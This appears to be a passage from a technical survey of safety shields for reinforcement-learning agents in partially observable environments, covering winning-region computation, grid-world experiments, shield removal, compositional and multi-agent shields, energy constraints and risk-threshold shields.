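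Masopust (2026) considers groups of identical agents with one supervisor designed from a common template, in *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems*. This supervisor is maximally permissive if the mapping from agents to template meets a consistency condition and a second, local one. Masopust proved that checking the consistency condition is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A polynomial-time test exists for deterministic systems in which the mapping never merges two unobservable events.

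Supervisors that force events instead of disabling them face a similar constraint. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that such a supervisor can achieve a given behavior exactly if, for each observed sequence, some set of forced events meets a consistency condition.

### Why a POMDP shield has a unique maximum

The shields for POMDPs described earlier avoid the conflict because they receive every action the agent takes. In x0, the shield can permit both u and c. If the agent takes u, the state estimator updates the support to {x1}, and the shield blocks c from then on. Permitting u does not widen the support, because the update uses the action the agent took, not all the actions the shield permitted.

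Any two zero-risk shields for the same model therefore compute the same support from the same history of actions and observations. If one permits action a and the other permits action b, a third can permit both, because permitting b does not change the support after a. Pooling all such permissions gives the maximal shield. A supervisor's support, by contrast, depends on its own earlier decisions. Cui and colleagues define one state estimate for a system on its own and another for the system under a particular supervisor. The second can be more precise because the supervisor has ruled out some sequences.

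Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive when the specification tolerates some risk. But this conflict arises even if every state and action is visible.

A shield that did not receive the agent's actions would be in the supervisor's position. Suppose it only gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, the agent can also wait, and u and waiting produce the same observation. If the first list includes u, the support becomes {x0, x1} and the shield must block c. If the first list leaves out u, the support stays {x0} as long as the press has not started, and the second list can include c. Each shield permits a sequence that the other must block, and a shield that permitted both sequences would also let the agent take u and then c. The same difficulty can arise when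 several agents cannot see each other's actions.

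## Six grid worlds: how much a shield blocks and when agents scan

The permitted actions for two doors can be listed in a few lines, but a model of even a small grid world can have thousands of states. Two linked studies show how shields behave at that scale. In 2021, Junges and colleagues published a method for computing winning regions, which they ran on six kinds of grid world. In 2023, Carr and colleagues published experiments in which agents learned by trial and error in the same six domains, with and without the resulting shields.

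### How agents gather information in the six domains

Two of the domains include an action that only gathers information. In Rocks, the grid contains two rocks, each either valuable or dangerous, and the agent has to carry a valuable one to a drop-off zone. The agent can sample a rock from an adjacent cell to learn with certainty which kind it is. A zero-risk shield has to stop the agent from collecting a rock that might be dangerous, but it can permit sampling, which is harmless. Sampling therefore has the same role as perfect listening in the example with two doors.

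In Evade, the agent has to get past a faster robot to reach a door, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In the version that Carr and colleagues used, the grid is six cells wide and the agent has a vision radius of two cells. The grid also has a safe area that the robot cannot enter.

In the other four domains, the agent learns about its situation only as a by-product of acting. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid from corner to corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy, with only noisy readings of its position and battery level. In Avoid, the agent has to keep its distance from robots that patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds, and knowing the routes helps it work out where the robots could be. In Intercept, the reverse of Evade, the agent has to meet a robot before the robot leaves through one of two exits, and it can see only nearby cells and a corridor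 in the middle of the grid.

Obstacle is a maze of traps where the agent is unsure where it starts and how far each move takes it. It observes only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. An unshielded agent that makes a risky move and survives can rule out every position from which that move would have ended in a trap. The shield blocks such moves, just as it blocked listening when listening could set off the trap. A shielded agent therefore has to narrow down its position in safer ways.

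### Building a winning region from simple policies

Junges and colleagues start from a method that Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies published in 2016 for finding a single memoryless policy, which picks its action from the current observation alone. Such a policy must treat all states that look alike in the same way, though it may choose at random between several actions. The method expresses the requirements for the policy as logical conditions, and a satisfiability solver searches for values that make them all true.

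The solver decides which actions the policy may take after each observation and which states the policy covers, meaning that it wins from them. It also gives each state a number, called its rank. The main conditions are:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
- No covered state is bad.
- If one of the policy's actions can lead from a covered state to another state, the policy covers that state too.
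- From every covered state except a goal state, one of the policy's actions can lead to a state of lower rank.

An agent that starts in a covered state therefore stays in covered states and never enters a bad one. It always has a route to the goal, because ranks cannot keep falling forever in a finite model. Wherever it is, it has a positive chance of completing that route, so it reaches the goal with probability one.

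One such search is not enough in the eleven-cell maze. From cells 6 and 8, the agent has to go north to avoid the bad cells below. Cell 7 looks the same, so a memoryless policy that does this also goes north in cell 7 and never gets down to the goal in cell 10. But the solver can find a memoryless policy for cells 1 and 5 that follows the corridor to cell 3 and then goes south twice. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, so the policy moves east or west at random there, which still brings the agent to cell 3 with probability one.

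The program then adds this policy to the model as a shortcut action that means "follow the known policy from here". Taking the shortcut counts as reaching the goal if the known policy wins from the current state, and as entering a bad state if it does not. In the next search, the solver can cover cells 6, 7 and 8 together with a policy that goes north and then takes the shortcut from cell 1, 3 or 5. The combined policy uses memory, since the agent goes north in cell 7 at first and south when it comes back, but the solver only has to search for memoryless policies.

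The program repeats the search, adding a shortcut each time, until the solver finds no further winning support. To save memory, it stores only the largest supports it has found. On a larger version of Rocks with 816 states, the search took 284 rounds and 13,650 calls to the solver. It finished in under 13 minutes on one core of a laptop and produced a region of about 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports.

### Restrictions that come from the computation

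The search can miss winning supports. Suppose states x and y look alike. In x, action a leads to the goal half the time and to y otherwise, while action b is fatal. In y, b leads to the goal half the time and to x otherwise, while a is fatal. An agent that knows it starts in x can alternate between a and b until it succeeds, so {x} and {y} are both winning. A memoryless policy cannot alternate, because the states look alike. Shortcuts would let the program add either support if the other were already in the region, but the region starts with neither.

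Elimination, the method described earlier for computing the maximal region, would keep both supports, because it starts with every support that contains no bad state and removes only those it can rule out. Junges and colleagues' program instead starts with the goal and adds the supports it can justify. A shield based on the program's result would block every action that might lead to {x} or {y}, even though those actions carry no risk.

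Giving the policy one bit of memory would solve this example. The program would make two copies of every state, one for each value of the bit, and then look for a memoryless policy in the doubled model. With enough memory, the method finds every winning support, but each further bit doubles the model again.

For comparison, Junges and colleagues also ran an exact method that always finds the maximal region. It finished on only three of their twelve test models, the smaller versions of Rocks, Refuel and Obstacle, and ran out of time or memory on the other nine. They report that the exact results on those three agreed with those of the faster search. In some of the other models, the faster search could have missed little, because the region it found already contained nearly every support. In Intercept, the region it found contains only a tiny fraction of the supports, and the comparison doesn't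 show whether the search missed many more.

Designers can also lose permitted actions by stopping the search early. If they need only one safe policy, the program can stop as soon as the region contains the agent's initial support. The table compares stopping at that point with running the search to the end, for the six models that Carr and colleagues later used.

| Domain | States | All belief supports | In the region after a full search | In the region after an early stop |
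|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁴ |
| Refuel | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 8.4 × 10⁶ |
| Evade | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁷ |
| Avoid | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁵ |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 6.2 × 10³ |
| Obstacle | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁵ |

In Refuel, the full search found about 14,000 times as many winning supports as the early stop, and took six seconds instead of two. In Avoid, it found about three billion times as many and took 167 seconds instead of ten. The regions from both searches keep the agent equally safe, but when Junges and colleagues let shielded agents move at random, those with the larger regions had visibly more freedom.

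A full search can still be infeasible for larger models, so *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also builds shields from smaller parts of a model.

### What the size of a region does and does not reveal

About nine in ten supports are winning in Evade, but only about one in 700,000 in Intercept. It would be wrong to conclude that the shield in Intercept blocks almost everything. The totals count every set of states that share an observation, whether or not an agent could ever have that set as its support. If n(z) states produce observation z, the total is

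Σ_z (2^n(z) − 1)

In the maze, this gives 20 supports, of which 14 are winning. An agent that starts with support {6, 7, 8} can encounter only 13 of the 20, even without a shield, and 10 of those are winning. The support {2, 4}, for example, never occurs, because the agent always knows which end of the corridor it came from.

The total number of supports depends mostly on the largest group of look-alike states. Obstacle has only 37 states and four observations but about 1.1 billion supports, close to 2³⁰. A group of thirty look-alike states would account for nearly all of them.

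A few unwinnable states can also make the winning region look tiny. If the agent cannot win from a state even when it knows it is there, no support containing that state is winning. One such state rules out just over half of the supports in its group, and twenty rule out all but about one in a million. Intercept is bound to have such states, for instance when the robot is about to leave through an exit and the agent is too far away to stop it. So although the share of winning supports is small, the shield may still leave the agent plenty of choice in the situations it actually meets.

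Permissiveness is easier to judge from the share of available actions that the shield allows along the agent's path. That share depends on where the agent goes. In Evade, Carr and colleagues found that the shield often blocked no actions.

### A model that allows too much movement

The regions above come from models with exactly the right transitions. A designer who is unsure how fast a robot can move may prefer to include too many. As explained earlier, the shield then remains safe if its specification only names states to avoid. Carr and colleagues' formal condition relates the model's transition probabilities P′ to the true ones P:

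P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇒ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

for all states s and s′ and every action a. In words, everything that can happen in the environment can also happen in the model. One sentence in the paper describes the condition the other way round, as if every transition in the model had to exist in the environment, but the proof needs the direction in the formula.

Even a small overestimate of the robot's speed can greatly enlarge the support. Suppose a robot moves at most one cell per step, in one of four directions. Three steps after the agent last saw it, it could be in any of up to 25 cells. If the model allows two cells per step, the limit rises to 85, more than twice the 36 cells of the grid in Evade. The agent would have to treat almost every cell it cannot see as a possible position of the robot. A scan would still show where the robot was, but that information would go out of date sooner.

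### Two decisions in one run of Evade

Carr and colleagues show two moments from the same run of a shielded agent in Evade. At step 9, the shield blocked south because the robot might have been close enough for a collision. The agent went east instead, which was just as useful for reaching the door, so it didn't need to find out where the robot was.

At step 25, the moment described at the start, the shield blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned. The shield could permit the scan because, whatever the result, the agent would still have a safe way to continue.

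In this run, the agent went around the first restriction and gathered information to deal with the second. One run cannot show how often agents choose to scan, or whether this agent had learned that scanning was useful.

The shield made scanning more likely only indirectly, by removing alternatives. Suppose an agent chooses at random among four directions and a scan. It scans with probability 1/5 when the shield blocks nothing, and with probability 1/3 when the shield blocks two directions. The shield does not reward scanning or compare the value of a scan with that of a move.

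### Why the shield had little effect on reward in Evade

Even though the shield prevented every collision in Evade, agents that learned with it earned only slightly more reward than agents that learned without it. Part of the reason is that the shield rarely blocked a move. When it did, the agent could usually make another move that was just as good, or scan. The blocked moves also rarely harmed agents that made them without a shield.

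The reward in Evade gives agents little incentive to avoid being caught. Carr and colleagues set a reward of 10 points for reaching the door and list no penalty for being caught, so a caught agent loses only the chance to earn those points. In Avoid, a caught agent loses 1,000 points.

An untrained agent also has difficulty reaching the door. When it chose at random among the actions the shield permitted, it reached the door in about 8% of runs, compared with about 1% for a random agent without a shield. The shielded agent can never be caught, so it must have used up its 350 steps in the other 92%. The guarantee for fair agents sets no time limit, but a learning algorithm gets no reward from a run that ends before the agent reaches the door.

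An agent can learn to scan only if runs with well-timed scans earn more reward than runs without them. When nearly all runs earn nothing, it has very little to learn from. In some experiments, agents also received extra reward along the way, which in Evade depended on the distance to the door. A scan does not move the agent closer to the door, so it earns none of this extra reward immediately, even if it makes a better route available later.

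Across the six domains, the extra reward made agents learn faster at first but sometimes led to worse final policies. It also seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. When agents could see the full state, those using REINFORCE, the study's main learning algorithm, quickly found the best policy in every domain, even without a shield. Learning in these grid worlds is therefore hard largely because the agents cannot see the full state.

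### Where the shield helped, and where it cost reward

Carr and colleagues illustrate the benefits of a shield using a simple environment with three regions. Region A is a safe dead end, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of disaster. An untrained agent that picks a region at random enters B in only a third of its runs. If the route to the reward is shorter through C, the agent may learn to prefer C before it experiences the disaster. A reach-avoid shield blocks both A and C, so every run takes place in B, where the agent can learn about reaching the goal.

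This effect is clear in Obstacle, where a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one with a shield reached the exit after about 47. REINFORCE learns from complete runs by making the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely, so it benefits when more runs end at the exit. A shielded agent also learned much faster when it received its belief support along with the raw observations. With the observations alone, it needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how to use them.

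In one experiment in Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only its observation did far better than an unshielded agent that received its observation, its belief support and a list of the actions a shield would have permitted. The unshielded agent had to learn from bad outcomes that the list mattered, whereas the shield blocked the other agent from taking any action that wasn't permitted.

Carr and colleagues also describe an unshielded agent taking a risk in Obstacle. The agent used DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action. At one point, its support contained positions in two columns of the grid. It estimated 784 points for going south, 733 for west, 687 for east and 606 for north, so it went south. It went south again on the next step, hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. If its support had contained only the positions in the more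 dangerous column, it would have estimated −456 points for going south. The agent accepted the danger in one column for an advantage in the other, whereas a zero-risk shield would have blocked the move.

In Refuel, the shield sometimes lowered the agent's reward. The rover's movements are uncertain, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal on one charge. The shield makes it turn back and recharge just before it could get too far from a charging station, so in very short runs it may never reach the goal. An unshielded agent risked running out of energy and often arrived in under 13 steps. This advantage faded as runs got longer, because the shielded rover had more attempts and so a better chance that one would succeed.

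The shield in Refuel blocks moves that could empty the battery, which its specification counts as a failure. This restriction is excessive only if one would accept an occasional empty battery in return for speed. A longer time limit makes the restriction less of a handicap without any change to the shield.

### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues propose using a shield early in training and then removing it. They intend this for tasks where the shield is stricter than necessary because entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical for safety. Removing the shield can also make the trained agent easier to verify, since the analysis no longer has to include the shield.

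The experiments tested two ways of removing the shield with REINFORCE, starting after 1,000 shielded episodes. The sudden version switched the shield off completely, while the gradual version applied it with a probability p that fell from one to zero. The agent could then occasionally take an action that the shield would have blocked, and learn from any penalty that followed.

The table gives the number of violations during and after learning, averaged over the six domains for 5,000 episodes. An episode can contain at most one violation.

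| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

After a sudden removal, the agent still remembered some good decisions, but it had never experienced the results of the actions the shield had blocked, so it had to learn their dangers by taking them. All 1,867 violations occurred after the removal, because the shield prevented any in the first 1,000 episodes. With gradual removal, agents committed far fewer violations, and their rewards stayed close to those of agents that kept the shield.

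Gradual removal led to few violations during learning partly because the shield still protected the agent while p was high. The five violations after learning are better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger on their own. But five is an average over six domains, and it would be the same if agents violated the specification 30 times in one domain and never in the other five.

Once p falls below one, the original guarantee no longer holds. At any step, the agent may take an action that the shield would have blocked, and the earlier result about the maximal region shows that such an action brings some probability of failure whatever the agent does next. *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning*, a tutorial survey, gives a weaker guarantee for an agent that follows a shield with probability β at each step and its own policy otherwise.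 The probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

(βα + (1 − β)σ)^T

Here α is the lowest probability that a single step under the shield is safe, and σ is the lowest probability that an unrestricted step is safe, when the agent takes the most dangerous action in the worst safe state. The survey gives the bound for visible states. Applying it to agents with hidden states would require replacing states with beliefs.

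For a zero-risk shield, α is one. In Rocks, σ would be zero, because an agent can still collect a rock after sampling it and finding it dangerous. The bound then becomes β^T. With β = 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, it guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe, and this guaranteed chance approaches zero as β does. A trained agent may do much better, since the bound covers the case where the agent makes the worst possible choice whenever the shield is off.

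Switching the shield on and off causes another problem when states are hidden. If the agent takes an action the shield would have blocked, its support may leave the winning region. If the support is still outside that region when the shield comes back on, no action satisfies the shield's rule, and the program needs some other way to choose one. The agent may still get back to safety by luck. In Evade, it could scan and return to a winning support if the robot turns out to be far away, but the scan may come too late if the robot is nearby.

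Even after the shield is completely removed, the agent may still depend on the model used to build it. In these experiments, the trained agent needed its belief support as input to choose actions, and the state estimator cannot compute that support without the graph of the POMDP. The unshielded agent still tracks where danger could be, and its rate of violations has been measured, but there is no proof that it will avoid them.

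## Shields built from parts or for several agents

Splitting forty look-alike states into four groups of ten cuts the number of possible belief supports from about a trillion to 4,092. A reduction of this size lets researchers compute shields for models too large to handle whole. A shield built from parts may block safe actions, because the computation for one part leaves out what could happen in the others. Shields for several agents can be too strict for a similar reason, since each agent has to act on its own observations.

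### Splitting a grid into rooms

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, by Sheng, Parker and Feng, adds shields to POMCP, a widely used planner that chooses each action while the agent is running. POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. It simulates thousands of possible futures from these particles and stores the results in a tree that branches with each action and observation. It then takes the action with the highest estimated return, receives an observation and continues from the matching branch.

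The researchers tested four shields. They computed the winning region either for the whole model (a centralized shield) or for parts of it (a factored shield). For each type, they checked actions either only at the root of the search tree, before the search began, or throughout the simulated futures.

One example is a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. The robot moves one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips two cells with probability 0.2. Each part of the model is one room plus the cells outside it that the robot can reach in one move. The program first computes a winning region for the room that contains the goal. For neighboring rooms, it then treats an exit as a goal if that exit is winning in the room it leads to, and it repeats this until the regions stop changing. The factored region is the union of the rooms' regions.

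Sheng and colleagues prove that this union is a valid winning region, but it can be smaller than the region for the whole grid. In a second grid, cells 2 and 3 of the top row belong to one room, and cells 4 and 5 to the next. The robot can reach the goal from cell 5. In cell 4 it risks hitting an obstacle if it goes east or south, but it can safely go back west. From cell 3, a move east has a 20% chance of carrying it past cell 4 to cell 5. If it keeps trying, it reaches cell 5 with probability one, so cell 4 is winning in the whole grid.

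The factored computation misses this because the robot's loop crosses the boundary between the rooms. The program would accept cell 4 if it had already accepted cells 2 and 3, but it accepts those only after accepting cell 4. The shield therefore blocks every move that might end in cell 4. Better sensors would not help, since the shield rejects cell 4 even when the robot's position is known exactly.

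The union also leaves out every support that does not fit within one room and its exits. So the shield has to block any action that could leave the robot unsure which of two distant rooms it is in, even if a single policy would be safe in both. An observation that identifies the room would help here.

The particles can also make the shield too permissive, because they are only a sample and may miss an unlikely state. Leaving a state out of the support never removes a permitted action, but it can add one that is unsafe in the missing state. The safety guarantee therefore depends on a large enough sample, and each run started with 10,000 particles.

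### Why the planner needs the shield inside its search

The table shows results averaged over ten runs for two models small enough for the centralized shield. Without a shield, the planner entered unsafe states 40 times per run in Refuel, which has 470 states here, and 0.7 times per run in Rocks, which has 4,157. With any of the four shields, it never entered an unsafe state in either model.

| Shield | Where it checks actions | Return in Refuel | Seconds per step | Return in Rocks | Seconds per step |
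|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 742 | 1.19 | 1,001 | 0.16 |
| Centralized | root only | −262 | 1.36 | 493 | 0.33 |
| Centralized | whole search | 905 | 0.81 | 1,021 | 0.36 |
| Factored | root only | −260 | 1.41 | 841 | 0.32 |
| Factored | whole search | 761 | 0.81 | 1,062 | 0.32 |

Factoring lowered the return in Refuel when the shield checked the whole search, but not in Rocks. With ten runs and no reported spread, these differences are weak evidence of how much permissiveness was lost. The gain in scale is clearer, since the centralized computation exceeded its one-hour limit on three of the nine models, while the factored one finished on all nine, including a version of Rocks with 1.2 million states. In that version, the agent earned 540 points when the factored shield checked the whole search, compared with 1,008 without a shield.

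The choice of where the shield checks actions made a much larger difference in Refuel. Both ways of checking use the same winning region, so apart from sampling errors they permit the same real actions. The low returns must therefore come from poor planning.

The two doors show how this can happen. Suppose listening is always accurate, getting out earns 10 points and being caught earns nothing. Listening loses 7 points and waiting loses 1. If the shield checks only the root, the simulations are unrestricted after the first action. Waiting once and then guessing earns 5 − 1 = 4 points on average in these simulations, while listening and then leaving earns 10 − 7 = 3, so the planner waits. At the next step, the shield still blocks both doors and the estimates are the same, so the planner waits again and never gets out.

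If the shield also applies inside the simulations, the planner can't guess. Listening at once earns 3 points and waiting first earns only 2, so the planner listens. The shield permits both listening and waiting but doesn't rank them. The planner can rank them because its tree has a branch for each result of listening, and in each branch the shield permits a door that it blocked before.

Unlike the learning agents in Evade, a planner can use its model to estimate the value of a scan before it has ever scanned, if the benefit comes soon enough to appear in its simulations.

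### Sub-shields that must all agree

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, combine the parts in a different way. They compute a sub-shield for each part and keep all of them. While the agent is running, each sub-shield receives only Bᵢ, the states of the full support B that lie in its own part. The agent may take an action only if every sub-shield permits it:

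ν(B) = ν₁(B₁) ∩ ν₂(B₂) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Bₙ)

A support can therefore span several parts, which the union of regions does not allow. Each sub-shield handles only sets of states from its own part, so there are far fewer supports to compute.

The method assumes that the parts together cover every state and that each part includes all the starting states within it. Each part must also contain the states just beyond its boundary and keep the transitions and observations of the full model. All parts must process the same history of actions and observations.

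Because the sub-shields share this history, an observation about one part can allow actions that another part was blocking. Suppose a robot might be in the top-left or top-right quarter of a grid, and only the sub-shield for the top-right quarter blocks a move east. If an observation rules out every cell in that quarter, its sub-shield no longer applies, and the robot may go east.

The researchers also suggest dividing a model by feature, for example by separating fuel from collisions. This can lose information that connects two features. Suppose a rover is either on the left with an empty battery or on the right with a full one. If it observes that it is on the right, its battery must be full. A sub-shield that tracks only the battery cannot infer this, so it continues to block long trips.

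Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no permitted action ever leads to a bad state, but not that the sub-shields always leave the agent an action. In the two-door example, if one part contains L and L* and the other contains R and R*, both sub-shields permit entering the dark passage, but they have no permitted action in common at the fork. A designer could avoid this by keeping look-alike states in the same part, but would then lose much of the saving.

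In the experiments, the researchers split Obstacle and Refuel into quarters, and Evade and Intercept into 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quarter and the robot's. For Obstacle with 101 states, this reduced the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. For Intercept with 49,235 states, computing the parts took 4,601 seconds, while the computation for the whole model had not finished after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The paper describes this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but among the models whose full size it lists, the largest handled in parts has only about five times as many states as the largest handled whole.

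Agents committed no violations with either type of shield. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs with sub-shields and 90% with a single shield, compared with 25% without one. After learning, the success rate was 95% with either shield and 40% without. Splitting the shield therefore reduced success during learning but not afterwards.

### Agents that cannot communicate

When several agents act at once, whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. If the agents cannot communicate, they may also have different supports. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) gives an example with four states, A to D. Agent 1 knows only that the state is A or C. If it is A, agent 2 knows only that it is A or B. If it is C, agent 2 knows only that it is C or D.

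Agent 1 can rule out state B, but agent 2 may not be able to. Agent 2 then has to allow for what agent 1 would do in B, which depends on what agent 1 would be unsure about there. Agent 1 therefore has to consider its own behavior in a state it knows is not the real one. With more states, this reasoning quickly becomes unmanageable.

In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) fix all the rules before the agents start. They first compute a shield that uses the full state to list the safe joint actions, which are combinations of one action per agent. They then look for lists of permitted actions, one for each agent and observation, that keep every possible combination safe when the agents choose independently.

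There may be no single best way to do this. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. In state s₀ they must choose the same number, and in s₁ different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the two states apart. If the rules make agent 1 always choose 0, agent 2 has to choose 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₁, which it cannot do. If they make agent 2 always choose 0, agent 1 can choose 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₁. As with the supervisors at the gate, giving one agent more freedom can leave the other with less.

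For each state, the program lists every way to divide the safe joint actions into separate sets for the agents, keeping only divisions to which it could not safely add another action. It then gives a satisfiability solver three families of constraints:

- For every state, the solver chooses exactly one of these divisions.
- If the division chosen for a state leaves out an action for some agent, that agent may not take the action after any observation it could receive in that state.
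- Every agent has at least one permitted action after every observation.

The agents' lack of information restricts them through the second family, which allows an agent to take an action only if the chosen divisions permit it in every state that could have produced its observation. The third family ensures that every agent has at least one action it may take. No algorithm can decide in general whether agents with different observations can stay safe together, so the method sometimes fails even when a shield exists.

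### Letting the shield remember more

In their basic form, these shields use only each agent's current observation and discard earlier ones, even if they are still useful. Melcer and colleagues tested this in Flashlight, where two agents must move at every step without colliding and can see only adjacent cells. An agent can switch on a light to see up to five cells away for one step, after which the light has to recharge. A shield without memory can use what the light revealed only during that step, although the other agent cannot get far in the next step or two.

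The table gives the average return on a six-by-six grid with random starting positions. The shields stored zero, one or two earlier observations.

| Steps to recharge | No memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Shield that sees the state | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

Memory made the most difference when the agents could use the light less often. Memory loosens the shield because a sequence of observations is consistent with fewer states than the last observation alone, so the agent has to satisfy fewer restrictions at once. Agents without a shield earned more than those with local shields, but they committed five to seven violations per 100 test runs.

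The computation grows exponentially with the number of observations remembered. With k possible observations, there can be up to kⁿ sequences of length n, and the solver needs a list of permitted actions for each. On this grid, the number of variables rose from 15,106 without memory to 602,990 with one earlier observation and 25.8 million with two. The time to compute the shield rose from under 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds and then to 273 seconds.

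In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) let each agent's shield track which situations are consistent with that agent's whole history. They show that even blind agents can avoid collisions if they follow a timetable fixed in advance. They also compared a strict shield with a permissive one in a test with two randomly moving agents and nine obstacles on a 4×4 grid. No collisions occurred with either shield. The strict shield often made agents stay where they were, and under it both agents reached their targets in about 5% of runs, regardless of how far they could see.

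Results with the permissive shield depended much more on what the agents could see. With a view of two cells, both agents reached their targets in 93% of runs. When they were blind, they did so in 30%, and in another 33% an agent reached a point where the shield could not guarantee that any action was safe. The strict shield had kept the agents out of such situations by often requiring them to stand still.

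### When gathering information uses up energy

Even a harmless test can be unsafe if it uses up energy that the agent needs later. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, consider agents with a limited battery that they can recharge only in certain states. For each support B and action a, their shield stores the lowest energy level τ(B, a) at which it permits the action. At energy level ℓ, the permitted set is

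ν(B, ℓ) = { a : ℓ ≥ τ(B, a) }

Suppose a robot is three moves from its only charger and must recharge to reach its goal. If each move or scan uses one unit of energy, the shield lets the robot scan only if it has at least four units. If the robot might also be five moves away, it needs six. A robot with five units that is really three moves away has enough energy to scan and then reach the charger, but the shield blocks the scan because the robot does not know how close it is.

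If an action uses different amounts of energy in different states, the new reading on the energy gauge can also rule out some states. The history that determines the support includes these readings.

They combined the shield with POMCP and applied it throughout the search. In a grid world, an underwater vehicle could use two units of energy to move in exactly the chosen direction, or one unit for a move that might drift sideways. It could therefore use extra energy to avoid becoming less certain of its position. On a 20-by-20 grid, the shielded vehicle never ran out of energy and reached its goal in 87% of runs. Without a shield, it ran out in 94% of runs and reached the goal in 5%.

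In a model of an electric car in Manhattan, the shield seemed to slow the agent down. The shielded car reached its goal in 50% of runs and never ran out of charge, while the unshielded car reached it in 56% and ran out in 1%. The researchers explain that the unshielded car took a quick route with a small risk. But each car had 100 runs, so the six-point gap could also be due to chance.

In their version of the tiger problem, listening uses one of the battery's ten units, and each time the agent recharges, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.2. An agent that was certain where the tiger was is therefore only 80% sure after recharging. Finding the treasure earns 500 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 5,000. The shield protects only the energy supply, so the agent may open either door.

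Ignoring the small penalty for each step, opening a door gains reward on average only if the agent is more than 91% sure. If readings are right 85% of the time, the agent needs two more readings for one side than for the other, which takes fewer than three readings on average. If they are right only 60% of the time, it needs a lead of six, which takes about 25 readings, far more than a full battery allows.

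With the better sensor, the shielded agent opened a door in 99.5% of 1,000 runs, and the unshielded agent did about as well. With the poorer sensor, the unshielded agent ran out of energy in 13% of runs and opened a door in 48.5%. The shielded agent never ran out, but it opened a door in only 57.3%. The shield ensured that it could always recharge and listen again, although each recharge made its earlier readings less reliable. Ajdarów and colleagues did not test a version where listening used no energy or the tiger stayed put, so the fall from 99.5% to 57.3% combines the effects of a poorer sensor and a limited battery.

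## Allowing a fixed probability of failure

A zero-risk shield permits few or no actions when chance affects every move. If each available action carries even a tiny probability of disaster, no policy is winning. If only a few actions are free of risk, the shield confines the agent to those. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a 5×3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. A zero-risk shield prevented this by blocking 98% of the agent's actions.

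A designer can instead set a risk threshold, such as 1%, and require that the agent fail with at most that probability. Heck and colleagues study what shields can guarantee under such a requirement in Markov decision processes (MDPs), where the agent and the shield see the exact state.

The threshold usually needs a time limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an event with a small chance of happening at every step will happen eventually. If the agent cannot avoid a risk of one in 10,000 per step, it fails with probability 1% within 100 steps and 63% within 10,000. The article therefore suggests limits such as mission length or battery life.

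In the article's demonstration, a delivery drone flies in wind that may push it into buildings. With a zero-risk shield, the drone learned to take a long detour. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, though it had some collisions during training.

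### Checking one step at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let val(a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, and let optval be the lowest such value in the current state. Their δ-shield permits a if

δ · val(a) ≤ optval

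With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the minimum risk.

In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, a learning agent won 84% of its training games with such a shield and 4% without. On a large board with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead and could not stop the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

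Heck and colleagues' first example shows why a δ-shield does not limit the total risk. An agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ in order. In s₀ and s₁, it can choose a careful action, which always leads to the next state, or a hasty one, which fails with probability 0.1. In s₂ it has only one action, which also fails with probability 0.1. An agent that is always careful fails with probability 0.1. One hasty action raises this to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and two raise it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

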